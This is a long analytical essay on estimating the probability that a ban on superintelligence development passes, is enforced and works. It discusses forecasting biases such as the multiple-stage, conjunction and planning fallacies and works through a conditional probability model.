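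One argument supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis without disputing the formula. It holds that even forecasters who try to condition each step on the earlier ones usually do too little of it, because the same general belief often lies behind several of their estimates. Consider a sceptic who is 80% sure that governments can't resist a profitable technology. If that is true, he gives a ban a 5% chance of passing and a 10% chance of being enforced. If it is false, he gives 50% and 70%. Overall, he gives passage a 14% chance and enforcement a 22% chance, and multiplying these gives about 3%. But in most of the futures where a ban passes, his belief is false. Once he takes this into account, his estimate for enforcement given passage is 53%, and the product is 7.4%.

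The same applies to disagreements between people. A trader who loses money three days in a row by betting against the market on different companies should hesitate before doing it again, even if he has a new reason each time. Someone who expected a ban to fail in committee, the House and then the Senate, and was wrong each time, has learned that people who see politics differently predict better than he does. He should probably trust their forecast of enforcement more than his own, even if he doesn't understand how they reached it.

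Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probabilities of later ones. Suppose legislators are equally likely to vote on a weak ban or a strict one, and that they pass the weak one 30% of the time and the strict one 10% of the time. If all we know is that a ban has passed, there is a 75% chance that it is the weak one. Passage is therefore evidence that the law is weak as well as evidence of political will, and an estimate that accounts only for the political will is too high.

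A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to agree on whether someone has committed the fallacy. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. He considered five ways humanity could avoid this: nobody builds superintelligence, ordinary training aligns it, better methods align it, people shut it down after a near miss, or it proves unable to defeat them. He then multiplied the chances that each would fail. He knew about the fallacy, said he had estimated each chance assuming the earlier ways had failed, and pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all.

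Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects that the stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient superintelligence for mass murder. The blogger had given misuse a separate 8%, so a reader who takes the 2.6% for the total risk would underestimate it by a factor of about four. Harms also criticises choosing a modest-sounding number for each step in isolation. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years has, perhaps without noticing, given it a 63% chance of dying out over the century.

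In the near-miss stage of the blogger's estimate, as Harms paraphrases it, people catch dangerous AIs, shut them down and ban them worldwide until researchers solve alignment. The blogger gave this a 60% chance, while the commenter gave a worldwide pause one chance in ten million. Much of the difference arises because the commenter had in mind governments that had seen no direct evidence of danger, whereas the blogger was imagining a world that had just survived an attack by an AI.

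### Other routes to the same result

With his list of ten, the commenter also assumes that a pause works only if everybody signs. He included countries such as Russia partly because they could buy chips from someone else. If governments controlled the chip supply, they might need only the United States, Taiwan, the European Union (for the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on) and China, which would have to restrain its own factories. Four independent decisions at 20% give 0.16%, and including the 10% alarm raises this to 6.6%. Past smuggling suggests that four governments would not stop every chip, but this approach requires far fewer governments to sign.

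A ban, or something close to one, could come about in several other ways. Congress could pass a law. A president could act alone under powers Congress has already granted, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. The United States and China could make a deal and press others to follow. Barnett adds that a temporary pause could become permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, and the suspension turned into a phase-out of all its nuclear plants.

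An estimate that covers only one route will be too low, but simply adding the routes together makes it too high, because some futures contain more than one of them. For two routes, the correct formula subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With four routes there are many overlaps to subtract. It is easier to list the routes in any convenient order and estimate how likely each one is to succeed *if none of the routes above it does*. The table does this with invented numbers.

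| Route | Chance considered alone | Chance if the routes above it fail | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Executive action | 8% | 4% | 3.6% |
| US–China deal | 10% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Control of the chip supply | 12% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Total | 40% | | 20.4% |

For example, there is a 90% chance that Congress passes no statute, and 4% of 90% is 3.6%. The numbers in the third column are lower than those in the second because every route needs frightened politicians, and if Congress has not acted, politicians are probably not very frightened. Inaction by Congress could also make another route more likely, since a president who wants a ban has more reason to act alone when Congress refuses.

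The routes also lead to different rules. The next president can revoke an executive order in a day, and control of the chip supply does nothing about the chips that companies already have. Each route therefore needs its own estimates for the later steps, and the forecaster should add the routes only at the end:

P(success) = sum over routes of P(this route comes first on the list) × P(enforced | this route) × P(effective | this route, enforced)

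If we add up the probabilities of the different routes to a ban and then multiply the total by a single probability of enforcement, we assume that an easily revoked order is as likely to last as a treaty.

### When the list of routes is too long

A hopeful person can inflate the estimate by listing many routes to a ban, just as a sceptic can deflate it by listing many stages. For example, someone might list ten ways a ban could come about, give each a 5% chance, and add them up to 50%. Correcting for overlap, assuming the routes are independent, lowers this only to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

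But suppose that none of the ten routes can succeed without a general political alarm, that the alarm has a 10% chance of happening, and that each route then has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, as the hopeful person said. At least one will almost certainly succeed if the alarm happens, but none can otherwise, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Assuming independence makes this estimate four times too high because only one route has to succeed. The same assumption made the commenter's estimate far too low because all ten of his events had to happen.

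This error is harder to catch than the multiple-stage fallacy because people seldom write the sum down. They say there are many ways for a ban to happen and leave the listener thinking a ban is likely. Also, few people distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so a list of thirty far-fetched ideas, each assigned 1%, appears to add 30 percentage points when it should add almost nothing.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

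*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer and more careful multiplication to estimate the probability that AI will transform the economy by 2043. It was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. For the contest, AGI meant AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities that somebody would develop it by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%, which they said surprised them.

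In the table, the last column is a rough judgement of how each step looks in late 2026.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough algorithms | 60% | More likely than it looked |
| AI learns tasks faster than people | 40% | Unclear, especially for physical tasks |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | More likely for desk work |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Driverless taxis in some cities, no cheap general-purpose robot in wide use |
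| Enough chips and power | 46% | More likely, after a construction boom |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | Bans proposed, none passed |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Open |
| No war derails it | 70% | Open |
| No pandemic derails it | 90% | Open |
| No depression derails it | 95% | Open |

The cost step lowers the product the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would take 100,000 to a million H100s, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. The models that now do professional software work run on far fewer chips, which suggests that the amount needed is towards the low end of that range. This does not refute the estimate, because the range includes 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about ten H100s, and the models cannot yet do everything a person can.

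Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that multiplying many steps underestimates the result. They conceded that almost any product of ten probabilities comes out low, so they checked whether they had missed any routes to AGI and whether each probability took the earlier steps into account. Their steps do not assume any particular algorithm. They raised the expected pace of factory building because a world close to AGI would build faster, and they raised the risk of war because rivals of the first country to reach AGI might attack.

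One critic replied, perhaps as a joke, that forecasters have a 90% chance of not setting the first number too low, 80% for the second and so on down to 50% for the sixth, so their chance of getting a six-step model right is only 8%. But this calculation also multiplies a long series of probabilities without conditioning each on the earlier steps, and a forecaster who is too pessimistic at one step is probably too pessimistic at the next.

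A better criticism is that the five technical steps share a cause that the paper played down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly speed up hardware progress, because chips are running into physical limits. But if AI systems do much of the research, success with algorithms makes better robots, cheaper chips and faster construction more likely. With the paper's original numbers, the technical steps multiply to about 1% and the other five to 38%. Raising the technical steps to 90, 90, 70, 80 and 80% brings the overall probability to about 14%, above the 10% that the paper considered hard to reach with reasonable inputs. Those numbers would have looked very optimistic in 2023 and look less so now, but the deadline is still 16 years away and slow progress in robotics could easily delay everything.

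A low probability of transformative AGI also would not show that a ban is unnecessary. A superintelligence that costs $10,000 an hour and has no robot body would not meet the contest's definition, but it could still be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that cost hardly matters for a system that needs to destroy humanity only once.

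## Optimistic bias in estimates of a ban

People who multiply the probabilities of many steps often make a ban look too unlikely, but most people instead imagine how a ban might come about and judge how plausible the whole story sounds. Psychologists have found several reasons why such judgements come out too high, though some of the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

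In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

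The longer scenario cannot be the more probable one, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more probable the *conjunction fallacy*. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist, and 85% of 142 students judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Doctors made the same mistake about patients' symptoms 91% of the time on average.

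Some critics think that people misread "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one of the two statements. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, accept that the fallacy is reliable but explain it as sound reasoning plus random noise. They also note that its frequency ranges from 80% or more for some events to almost never for others.

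The Istanbul experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. Similarly, someone who thinks a ban more likely after hearing a story about how one might pass may be correcting an oversight. They would be making a mistake if they judged the story more probable than a ban of any kind.

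Stories in which one event causes the next seem to be especially misleading. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% of respondents chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgement raises the second.

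The usual story about a ban has this form. A frightening accident leads to a treaty, and the treaty keeps the world safe. Suppose that such an accident has a 20% chance of happening, that a treaty has a 30% chance of following it, and that the treaty then has a 50% chance of working. The whole story has a probability of

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

A listener who pictures the accident vividly may forget that it probably won't happen and put the chance of a treaty near 30%, when the chance of both an accident and a treaty is 6%. If she is also sure that a treaty prompted by the accident would work, she may give the whole scenario a 30% chance, which is higher than the chance of the accident alone.

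### Events that need several successes

People overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, even when no story connects them. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between gambles, some of which depended on a single event and others on a series of events. In a comparison that Tversky and Kahneman later made famous, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was only about 0.48 (0.9⁷), compared with 0.5 for the first. They seem to have given more weight to the 90% than to the number of draws.

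The same tendency makes people underestimate the chance of events that need only one success in many attempts. The probability of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, but people preferred the even bet.

Later researchers have confirmed that people overestimate conjunctions, but have had more trouble explaining why. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. Practice may not remove the bias. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the separate events. The participants' estimates of the combinations then tracked the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high. Similarly, a veteran lobbyist might know which of two bills is more likely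 to pass and still overestimate the chances of both.

These errors can bias estimates of a ban in either direction. Someone who thinks each step is fairly likely to succeed will tend to overestimate the chance that all of them do, and may also underestimate the chance that at least one secret project escapes the inspectors. But a sceptic who thinks each route to a ban is unlikely to work may underestimate the chance that at least one of them will.

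This is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint that conjunctive estimates come out too low. He criticised people who multiplied written estimates, whereas Bar-Hillel studied people who judged the overall probability by intuition, so the same person can easily make both mistakes.

### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

The standard evidence that people are too hopeful comes from Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how likely they were, compared with their classmates, to experience each of 42 events. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. They could not all be right, because the students' actual chances must average out to the group's average.

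Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique with the same main title, showed that people with no bias at all could produce this pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give an example. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Suppose that everybody knows their own future and rates their risk on the usual scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get cancer answer +3, and the other 94% modestly answer −1. The average is

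0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would read this as optimism, although every answer is correct. The scale doesn't go high enough for the answers of the unlucky few to balance the rest. In five studies that controlled for such effects, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that in 2020 Chan and Feldman repeated a 1984 study by Weinstein and found the same pattern, with weaker effects. This does not answer the criticism that the pattern is an artefact of the method, because an artefact would reappear whenever somebody repeated the method. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* gives a better reply. It distinguishes four kinds of unrealistic optimism and argues that the criticism mainly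 affects one, in which a whole group compares itself with the average person. The criticism has much less force when researchers compare a prediction with what happened.

Something other than desire may be distorting the estimates. Harris and colleagues cite experiments by Joachim Vosgerau in which people overestimated the probability of both good and bad outcomes compared with neutral ones, though another team failed to reproduce the result for good outcomes. If Vosgerau is right, people overestimate the probability of whatever matters to them, so a campaigner who fears extinction and wants a treaty might overestimate the probability of both.

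So it would be unfair to dismiss a hopeful forecast just because its author wants a ban. All of these experiments also studied situations fairly different from politics. Weinstein's students were thinking about their own lives, and nobody seems to have measured how accurately campaigners for an AI ban judge its chances.

### Planning from the inside

The evidence about plans is more relevant, because it compares predictions with results. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average they predicted 34 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had not finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished by then.

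To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 7% concerned past experience, and 3% concerned what might go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky had called this focus on the plan for the task at hand the internal perspective, in contrast to the external perspective, in which people consider how similar tasks turned out. Most students could remember missing earlier targets, but they attributed their own delays to temporary, one-off causes more than they did their friends' delays.

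This planning fallacy is one of the better-supported findings in the field. *Backward planning*, a later paper on possible remedies, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and professional work.

Advocates of a ban are in the same position as the students. They know which legislators are wavering, which hearing comes next and which polls are favorable, so they can imagine how a law would pass. They can also attribute every past defeat to something that need not happen again, such as a hostile president or an election that left too little time to pass a bill. Each explanation may be true, but if bills on a subject have failed ten times for ten different reasons, the next one is more likely to fail for an eleventh reason than to pass.

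A ban can fail by passing too late. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. If a campaign ran late in the same proportion, a law that its leaders expected in five years would take about eight. If somebody built superintelligence in year seven, the law would come too late, even though the leaders were right that it would pass. The comparison is loose, because students control most of their own work and campaigns have very little control over Congress. The students' predictions were still informative, because those who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

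Public predictions may also differ from private ones. Buehler and colleagues mention that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately give optimistic figures to win approval. A campaigner who tells donors that victory is close could be doing the same, so her words may not be her actual estimate.

### When "a law" turns into "a law that works"

A hopeful person can overestimate the probability of a ban by changing its definition partway through the estimate, from "some law about AI" to "a law that protects humanity". The narrow and strict bans compared earlier can be confused in the same way.

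Congress can be much more likely to pass some regulation of AI than to ban dangerous development, even without accounting for enforcement. In Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, people bet play money on what Congress would do before 3 January 2027. At one point the prices implied a 46% chance of restrictions on deepfakes of real people, and a 13% chance of restrictions on AI models above a certain size or amount of compute. Headlines could describe either as Congress regulating AI, but only the second comes near a ban on development, and even that might require no more than extra paperwork.

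### Reasons to be too pessimistic

People inclined to call a ban hopeless have biases too. Many believe that nobody can stop a profitable technology. As Maas argued about abandoned weapons, people remember the inventions that spread and forget the ones that didn't, so the belief feels better supported than it is. Outside observers can also overcorrect. Buehler and colleagues gave observers information about students who were about to do an assignment. On average, the students predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5, but the students actually took 6.8. The observers' predictions were no more accurate than the students'.

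Opponents of a ban also have motives to be pessimistic about it. A company that wants to build superintelligence gains if legislators think a ban would never pass, since few politicians will spend a year on a bill they expect to fail. A politician who does not want a ban may find it more comfortable to say that it would not work. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and thinking it undesirable gives him a reason to welcome the conclusion that it is infeasible. That does not make the conclusion false, just as a campaigner's hopes do not make her estimate false.

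The AI industry's lobbyists can lose. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from groups as different as the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Winters was on the winning side and had reason to praise it. Stopping a measure in Congress is also much easier than passing one, so this defeat is better evidence of the limits of lobbying than of the prospects of a ban.

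Predicting that a ban will fail can make it more likely to fail. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), Samuel Hammond wrote that a widespread belief that nothing will happen can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the reverse is also true. He offered no data. But suppose a ban has a 2% chance of passing if donors and legislators think it hopeless and stay away, and a 15% chance if they take it seriously. Then a forecast of 2% is accurate if everybody believes it, and so is a forecast of 15%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong either way, because taking the ban seriously raises its chance only to 15%.

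A forecaster can give both numbers and say what each assumes. She should not inflate her estimate to help the cause, partly because supporters who believe a ban is coming anyway may stop working for it.

### How forecasts of AI laws turned out

Hammond's article is a useful test case because he put money on it. Writing in August 2023, he thought the probability of major AI legislation within 12 to 18 months might not be high in absolute terms but was higher than most people believed. He compared the moment to early 2020, when few people had grasped what Covid would do. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief act two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and Hammond expected an equally sudden awakening about AI. He bet $800 against Ezra Brodey's $400 that Congress would pass "major AI regulation" by 10 January 2025. To break even on such a bet, he needed a probability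 *p* with

400*p* = 800(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3

That is high in absolute terms. Either he was more confident than his opening sentence suggests, or he was willing to pay to make his point.

The terms were generous to him, since the law did not have to be good or comprehensive and could cover any one of several subjects, from data privacy to training runs. Even so, Congress appears not to have passed a qualifying law. Manifold lists a market on the same question, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, at 3%. Some months after the deadline, *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, said Congress had "ultimately produced little AI regulation" since ChatGPT appeared, while the states took the lead.

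Hammond was right that legislatures can move fast in a crisis and that forecasts based on quiet years miss this. But for his prediction to come true, AI had to advance quickly, the advance had to alarm Congress, and Congress had to respond with a law, all before the deadline. He expected GPT-5-level models within a year, but OpenAI took two years to release GPT-5. The mood in Congress also changed in a direction he had not predicted. According to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the debate there was far more fearful in 2023, and by 2025 the dominant concern was the race with China.

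More cautious forecasters did better. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates ...*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd whether the government would enact binding rules on AI systems or their development before 2026. Judging by its *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd gave this about 4% at the start of May 2025 and 1% by the end, and no such law passed.

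A much smaller group of traders did worse in Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*. They put the chance of a law with safety requirements for AI models at 34% before 2026, 69% before 2029 and 66% before 2030. The last two estimates can't both be right, because any law in force before 2029 would also have been in force before 2030. With so few traders, nobody had much reason to correct the prices.

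These results favour the pessimists, but less than they seem to. If three such laws each had a 1% chance, the chance that none of them passed was 97%. If each had a 5% chance, it was still 86%. Three failures hardly help to distinguish 1% from 5%, and the actual questions overlapped so much that they provide even less evidence than three separate ones would. They also all concern the years before the accidents of 2026, and somebody who always predicts that Congress will do nothing will have an excellent record until the year it acts.

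### Correcting the estimate

The usual advice is to start from a reference class. *Planning Fallacy*, another online essay, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring what is special about this one. For an American ban, that means starting from the low share of bills that become law, or from a closer precedent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares the fight over state AI laws with digital privacy, where recent bills in Congress failed because of disagreement about whether federal law should override state law. A ban may be even harder to pass, since privacy laws have many supporters and few of their opponents think the laws would let China overtake the United States.

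The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Buehler and colleagues gave three groups of students a computer assignment. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second recalled how they had done on similar assignments before predicting. The third also described how their past habits might affect this assignment.

| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by the predicted time |
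|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past experience made little difference by itself. When students applied it to their predictions, the bias disappeared, but individual predictions were still off by about two days, with errors in both directions instead of mostly one. Students who had based their predictions only on their past record would have been far too pessimistic. A base rate is therefore a good starting point, but it needs adjusting for the case at hand. A campaigner who knows the base rate but considers her own bill an exception has probably not used it at all.

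Fixed resolution criteria keep a forecaster from changing what counts as success. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question is a good model. To count, a law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not count, and according to the question's background text, the Take It Down Act does not directly regulate AI systems. These criteria would need changes for a ban, because they could count a law that only made companies publish safety reports and would exclude an executive order that stopped all large training runs. A forecaster should write her own criteria for each step before she picks any numbers. This will not make her less hopeful, but it will let other people check whether she was right.

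A group can also try to reduce optimism by supposing that it is 2040 and the ban has failed, then having each member explain what went wrong. Buehler and colleagues cite several experiments in which considering alternative scenarios reduced overconfidence. In their own thesis study, though, imagining the worst brought the average prediction closer to the truth without making the typical error smaller. A detailed story of failure can also mislead, just as a detailed story of success can, so people who already think a ban is hopeless would do better to imagine that it has worked and explain how.

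Counting cases instead of judging percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when they do this. Psychologists disagree about whether this is because counting makes the overlap visible or because the word "probable" is ambiguous. Either way, someone who imagines 1,000 futures and counts 200 with an accident will find it hard to claim that 300 have both an accident and a treaty. Betting seems to help less. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on Linda, 56% still committed the fallacy.

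Finally, a forecaster can estimate the outcome both directly and by steps, and look for the reason if the answers differ. Suppose a campaigner feels there is a 25% chance that a ban passes, holds and lowers the risk. By steps, she gets 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. She might notice that her 25% came from picturing a treaty after a disaster, and that she forgot to ask how likely the disaster was. She might also notice that her 0.4 for enforcement assumed today's governments instead of governments frightened enough to have passed a ban. If she raises it to 0.6, the product becomes 9%, and she should lower her direct guess until she can believe both numbers at once. Averaging 25% and 6% would preserve both mistakes.

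## A worked estimate of the whole chain

Every step of this estimate refers to the same ban, a prohibition on developing superintelligence that binds at least the United States and China and takes effect before anyone has built one. Nobody has measured the inputs, so the values here are illustrative. Readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Two kinds of future

Shared alarm affects every step, so the estimate treats alarmed and unalarmed futures separately. In alarmed futures, leaders in both Washington and Beijing come to see superintelligence as a threat to their own survival while they can still stop it. All other futures count as unalarmed.

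| | Alarmed | Unalarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of future | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| P(passed) | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| P(enforced, given passed) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| P(effective, given passed and enforced) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Product of all four | 0.036 | 0.002 |

The chance of alarm is well below one half because the accidents of July 2026 mostly led politicians towards milder rules, and the two governments have agreed only to talk. But it is well above zero because opinion can shift suddenly, Trump leaves office in January 2029, and more capable systems will probably cause worse accidents.

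Alarmed governments may still fail to pass a ban. The US Senate failed to pass gun control after the Sandy Hook shooting, and AI companies are far richer than the opponents of gun control, so this estimate puts the probability of a ban at 0.4 if governments are alarmed. Unalarmed governments would have to agree to a ban for some other reason, perhaps as part of a trade deal. Their probability is set at 0.03, which is close to the success rate of ordinary bills.

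These inputs give passage a chance of 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.03, or 12.25%. That is higher than the 5% chance of a US–China treaty before 2030 listed on the Metaculus page for *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the 5% would grow to about 12% in nine years, so the estimate assumes either that passage has nine years to happen or that the forecasters were too pessimistic. In June 2026, about 1,700 people on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI by May 2028. Somebody who thinks superintelligence will follow within two years of that should put the chance of passage nearer 5%.

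For enforcement, Scher and colleagues believe that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. The 0.6 allows for the agreement starting late or collapsing politically. It is slightly above the 50% suggested by earlier prohibitions, based on how often authorities stopped the best-known violation. The 0.3 reflects the record of American chip controls, which the government itself undercut.

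A joint ban could allow years of additional safety research, but researchers might waste the time or companies might race when the ban ends, so 0.6 seems a fair probability that it would be effective. Governments that never feared the technology would probably sign a weaker ban, such as one that didn't restrict research, so the probability for their ban is 0.3.

Adding the two kinds of future gives

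0.036 + 0.002 = 0.038

or about 3.8%. Out of 10,000 imagined futures, 1,225 contain a ban, about 668 contain one that governments enforce, and 380 contain one that also lowers the risk. All but 20 of those 380 are alarmed.

### What the averages would give

Suppose the forecaster had used the average for each step instead. Passage averages 0.1225, and enforcement and effectiveness both average 0.375:

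0.1225 × 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.017

The answer, 1.7%, is less than half of the correct one. The 0.375 is an average over all futures, three-quarters of them unalarmed, but bans seldom pass in those. Of the 1,225 futures with a ban, 1,000 are alarmed. The chance of enforcement given passage is therefore

0.816 × 0.6 + 0.184 × 0.3 ≈ 0.545

Among futures in which governments also enforce the ban, 90% are alarmed, which makes the chance of effectiveness 0.570. Multiplying the conditioned numbers recovers the first result:

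0.1225 × 0.545 × 0.570 ≈ 0.038

### Which inputs matter

| Change to one input | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| Chance of joint alarm 0.1 instead of 0.25 | 1.7% |
| Chance of joint alarm 0.5 | 7.3% |
| Passage in alarmed futures 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Enforcement in alarmed futures 0.8 instead of 0.6 | 5.0% |
| Passage in unalarmed futures 0.06 instead of 0.03 | 4.0% |

Doubling the chance that unalarmed governments pass a ban hardly changes the 3.8% total, because nearly all of it comes from scenarios in which governments have become alarmed. That has not happened yet, though most of the public argument about a ban concerns the present Congress and president.

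Changing every input at once produces a much wider range. A cautious forecaster might put the chance of joint alarm at 0.1, and the chances of the three later steps at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with alarm and 0.01, 0.2 and 0.2 without it, which gives a total of 0.36%. A hopeful forecaster might put the chance of alarm at 0.5, and the later steps at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 with alarm and 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4 without it. That total is 19.6%, about 55 times as high.

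The forecasters disagree most about what a government does once it understands the danger. The cautious forecaster's total would rise to 1.6% if she adopted only the hopeful estimate of the chance that governments become alarmed, and to 3.9% if she instead adopted only the hopeful view of how alarmed governments behave.

The hopeful view rests on Scher's argument that leaders who understand the danger have nothing to gain from cheating. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees and adds that such leaders would want to help enforce a treaty. Miotti takes a similar view in *Persuasion*. The page cites as evidence North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them. The example also counts against the hopeful view, because a ban on superintelligence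 has to stop countries from building it at all. The cautious forecaster expects frightened leaders to conclude, as North Korea's did, that the danger lies in letting somebody else have it first.

### From probability to risk

Suppose a working ban lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, say from 20% to 5%. A reduction that large is possible only if the original risk is at least 15%. The expected reduction is 0.038 × 15, or about 0.57 points.

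Bans that pass and then fail are more common than bans that work. They make up 8.45% of futures, and they may do harm, for instance by moving research to less careful developers. If each raises the risk by two points, the expected loss is about 0.17 points, which leaves a net reduction of 0.40. The harm would cancel the benefit entirely at

0.57 / 0.0845 ≈ 6.75 points

This break-even point depends only on how often a ban works *once it has passed*, which is 31% of the time here. The cautious forecaster puts that chance at about 12%, so a failed ban would cancel the benefit if it raised the risk by just 2.1 points. For the hopeful forecaster, the break-even increase is about 23 points. Someone who doubts that governments would enforce a ban therefore has more reason to fear that passing one would backfire.

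In this estimate, a ban's effect depends on the kind of future in which it passes. In alarmed futures, 36% of the bans that pass also work, and passing one lowers the risk by about 4.1 points on average. In unalarmed futures, only 9% work, and passing one *raises* the risk by about half a point. If these inputs are anywhere near right, a campaigner who persuaded unconvinced governments to sign a ban would do slight harm, unless the campaign also convinced them of the danger.

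The model leaves out that alarm comes in degrees and that one government may become alarmed years before the other. The benefit of a working ban may also differ between alarmed futures and others. It could be larger in alarmed futures if leaders are frightened because the danger really is greater, or smaller if frightened leaders would have found other ways to reduce the risk. Since 95% of successes are in alarmed futures, the estimate depends mostly on the benefit there. If that benefit were 10 points instead of 15, the net reduction would fall from 0.40 to about 0.22.

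The model also gives no value to partial success, which it counts as no ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If such a slowdown had a 10% chance in futures without a ban and lowered the risk by three points, it would reduce expected risk by about 0.26 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the ban.

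### When a small chance is worth working for

People often treat a low probability as a reason to give up. In the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, about a group that campaigns for a pause, one participant calls a meaningful pause "incredibly unlikely". Another replies that he thinks it unlikely that AGI will take longer than ten years, and that this is no argument against working on safety. He is right that the probability alone settles little. A campaign can be worthwhile when success is improbable, if it makes success noticeably less so, and pointless when success is likely, if the ban would pass anyway. What a campaigner needs is

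value of effort = change in P(success) × benefit of success − change in P(failed ban) × harm of a failed ban

and then a comparison with what the same money and work would achieve elsewhere.

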